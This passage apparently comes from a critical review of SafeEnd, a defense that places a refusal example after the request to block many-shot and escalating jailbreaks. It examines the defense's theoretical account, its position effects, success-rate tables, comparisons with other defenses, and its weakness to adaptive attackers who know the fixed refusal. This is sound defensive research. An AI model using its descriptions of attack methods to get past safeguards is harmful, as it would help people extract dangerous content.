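Here η (eta) is the step size, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on demonstration i, and ∇Z(x) describes how the activity responds to changes in the weights. The formula is called first-order because it leaves out terms that depend on the square or higher powers of the step.

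The paper presents this as a proof that demonstrations push the model in the same direction as training would. The calculus shows what a small training step would do to the activity, but the second step of the argument assumes without proof that reading a demonstration amounts to such a training step.

To support the assumption, the researchers use a result about single layers of a transformer. Suppose that A is the output of an attention layer with some extra text in the prompt, B is its output without that text, and W is the weight matrix that comes next. The model computes W·A. It would get exactly the same result without the text if W were replaced by

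W + W·(A − B)·Bᵀ/‖B‖²

because multiplying this matrix by B gives W·B + W·(A − B), which is W·A. In this sense, any piece of context is equivalent to a temporary change in the weights. However, the identity holds for lorem ipsum as well as for harmful demonstrations, so it doesn't show that the change resembles harmful training.

The first-order formula is also a poor fit for the drift it was meant to explain. It averages over the demonstrations, so if they all have similar gradients, 16 of them produce about the same change as one. The drift would grow with N only if the step size also grew or the formula summed the gradients, as the paper's formula for real fine-tuning does. The approximation is also most reliable for small changes, whereas a successful attack turns a refusal into a harmful answer.

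The researchers accept that the account is an approximation that leaves out some details of the architecture and of a model's safety training. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same demonstrations and compare the resulting change in activity with the drift. The account would have good support if the drift pointed in the same direction as that change much more often than the changes caused by harmless text of equal length did.

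### Why the end of the prompt matters

The researchers explain SafeEnd in the same terms. The harmful demonstrations push the activity one way, the refusal pushes it back, and the total change is the sum of the two. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat very different harmful requests in much the same way, which makes the refusal's push unusually strong and concentrated.

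They then moved the example to other places in the prompt:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Gradual escalation, HarmBench | Gradual escalation, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In-Context Defense with ten refusals reached 55.0% on the HarmBench many-shot attack, so ten refusals in the prompt were far less effective than one at the end. This helps explain the weak result on Claude 2.0, where the refusals came before all the harmful demonstrations.

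The simple additive account predicts that position has no effect, because a sum is the same in any order. A more detailed version could allow for a position effect, since in real fine-tuning the most recent examples can partly overwrite earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the latest text. Dai and Patel had already found that harmful demonstrations raised compliance much more when they came last, including on Llama-3.1-8B.

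The designers' explanation also conflicts with how these models process text. In Llama and Qwen, the activity at each token depends only on the text up to that token. An example placed after the request can't change the activity at the request, where the researchers measured the drift. It can only affect later tokens, including the answer. SafeEnd therefore can't work the way the paper describes, by moving the request back to the harmful region. The model may instead be imitating the refusal that comes just before its answer.

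The effect sizes also look more like an override than a correction of fixed strength. SafeEnd cut Llama's odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 40 against the plain many-shot attack on HarmBench, and by a factor of about 470 against the stronger many-shot attack on AdvBench, which had succeeded 96.0% of the time. Both attacks then succeeded between 4% and 5% of the time. If the refusal reduced the odds by the same factor each time, the stronger attack should have kept more of its advantage.

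To find out how much of the effect comes from refusing, researchers could put other short texts in the same place, such as a harmless question with an ordinary answer, a warning, or a refusal of a clearly harmless request. They should also vary the wording, because every harmful request in the attack demonstrations began with "How can I", and so did the request in SafeEnd's example. The refusal may have been especially effective because it looked like the newest item in the attacker's series. That can't be the full explanation, since the defense also stopped the multi-turn attacks, but the similarity could have made the many-shot results better than they would be against more varied demonstrations.

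### Newer comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also tested safe examples against attacks by demonstration, placing the safe examples after the attacker's demonstrations and immediately before the final request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, eight harmful examples had raised the success rate of the text attack from 21.5% to 53.1%. Adding eight safe examples lowered it to 36.5%, canceling about half of the increase.

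These examples also came late in the prompt, but they were much less effective than SafeEnd's single refusal. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and attacks were different. Still, the contrast suggests that placing a defense after the final request may matter more than placing it near the end of the prompt.

The safe examples reduced performance in ordinary use. When the researchers added eight of them to every prompt, the average benchmark score of the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B fell from 79.1 to 76.8. They therefore trained a detector to estimate how risky each prompt is. The system leaves low-risk prompts alone, adds safe examples to uncertain ones, and can refuse the most dangerous ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the text attack's success rate to 24.4%, and the benchmark average was 71.5, close to the undefended model's 72.1.

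Outright refusals probably account for much of the improvement from 36.5% to 24.4%, because the detector reduces the number of prompts that receive safe examples. If so, much of the extra protection comes from filtering and little from in-context learning.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) makes a broader comparison and also favors filtering, although none of its 19 attacks was a many-shot or In-Context Attack. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, In-Context Defense reduced attack success rates by an average of 12.1% of their original value across five attacks that the researchers chose as representative. Two small guard models that screened the user's input reduced them by 86.7%. The guards also harmed ordinary use more, lowering a measure of answer quality by 9.6%, compared with 1.5% for In-Context Defense.

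Luo and Han counted an attack as successful if any of its attempts worked, and allowed between 5 and 80 attempts per request. This test is harder than the one in the original paper and more realistic for a public chatbot. With a 4% attack success rate, like SafeEnd's on Llama, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 87%, though real attempts on the same request aren't independent.

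The comparison also needs an undefended baseline. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models refuse many attacks on their own, so a low attack success rate with a defense may have little to do with the defense. With SafeEnd, the rates were similar for GPT-4o (4.5%) and Llama (4.2%), but without it they were 10.2% and 63.5%.

### Attackers who know the defense

SafeEnd always uses the same published example, so an attacker can find out exactly what text will follow the request and write the rest of the prompt with that in mind. Some of the paper's four attacks adjust to a conversation as it develops, but the paper doesn't test one built specifically to defeat the added refusal. It lists more adaptive attackers as future work.

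The original paper tested In-Context Defense against adaptive attacks only with searched-for prompts such as adversarial suffixes, and the defense was much less effective there. Its average success rate against the suffix search was still 40%, down from 65%. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that stronger adaptive attacks and very diverse harmful contexts remain difficult for defenses of this type. SafeEnd has not yet been tested in this way, so its near-zero rates apply only to attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it.

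A developer could vary the example refusal or combine it with other measures, such as removing turn markers from the user's text or telling the model in a system message to treat supplied text as evidence. Like input sanitization, the example refusal can't protect an open model that attackers run themselves.

### The learning underneath

SafeEnd uses a refusal to counter the behavior the model learns from harmful demonstrations, but it doesn't prevent that learning. The model reads the refusal after the whole attack and before it answers, so its activity at the request is the same as it would be without the defense.

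Success rates with SafeEnd stayed flat up to 256 demonstrations, but the defense could have produced nearly the same numbers by lowering the starting point of the attack curve without changing its slope. On Qwen, the undefended rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.3. If SafeEnd only lowered the odds by a constant factor and the rate with 256 demonstrations was 3.5%, the rate with 32 would have been about 1.5%, a difference of two requests in a hundred. On Llama, the undefended rate peaked at 64 demonstrations, so longer attacks didn't keep getting stronger even without a defense.

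Researchers could settle this by keeping the late refusal in place and measuring the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers as the number of demonstrations rises from zero to several hundred. If it still falls, the defense has only delayed the attack, though the attack might then need more demonstrations than any context window can hold. If it stays flat and high, the late refusal limits the effect of the demonstrations even though the model has learned from them.

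The difference between stopping a behavior and stopping the learning matters most for agents, which plan, use tools and store information over many steps. Mia and colleagues found that a defense can block an unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remains unsafe. A refusal added just before the final answer cannot change what the agent has already done, and the harmful demonstrations stay in its context for the next step.
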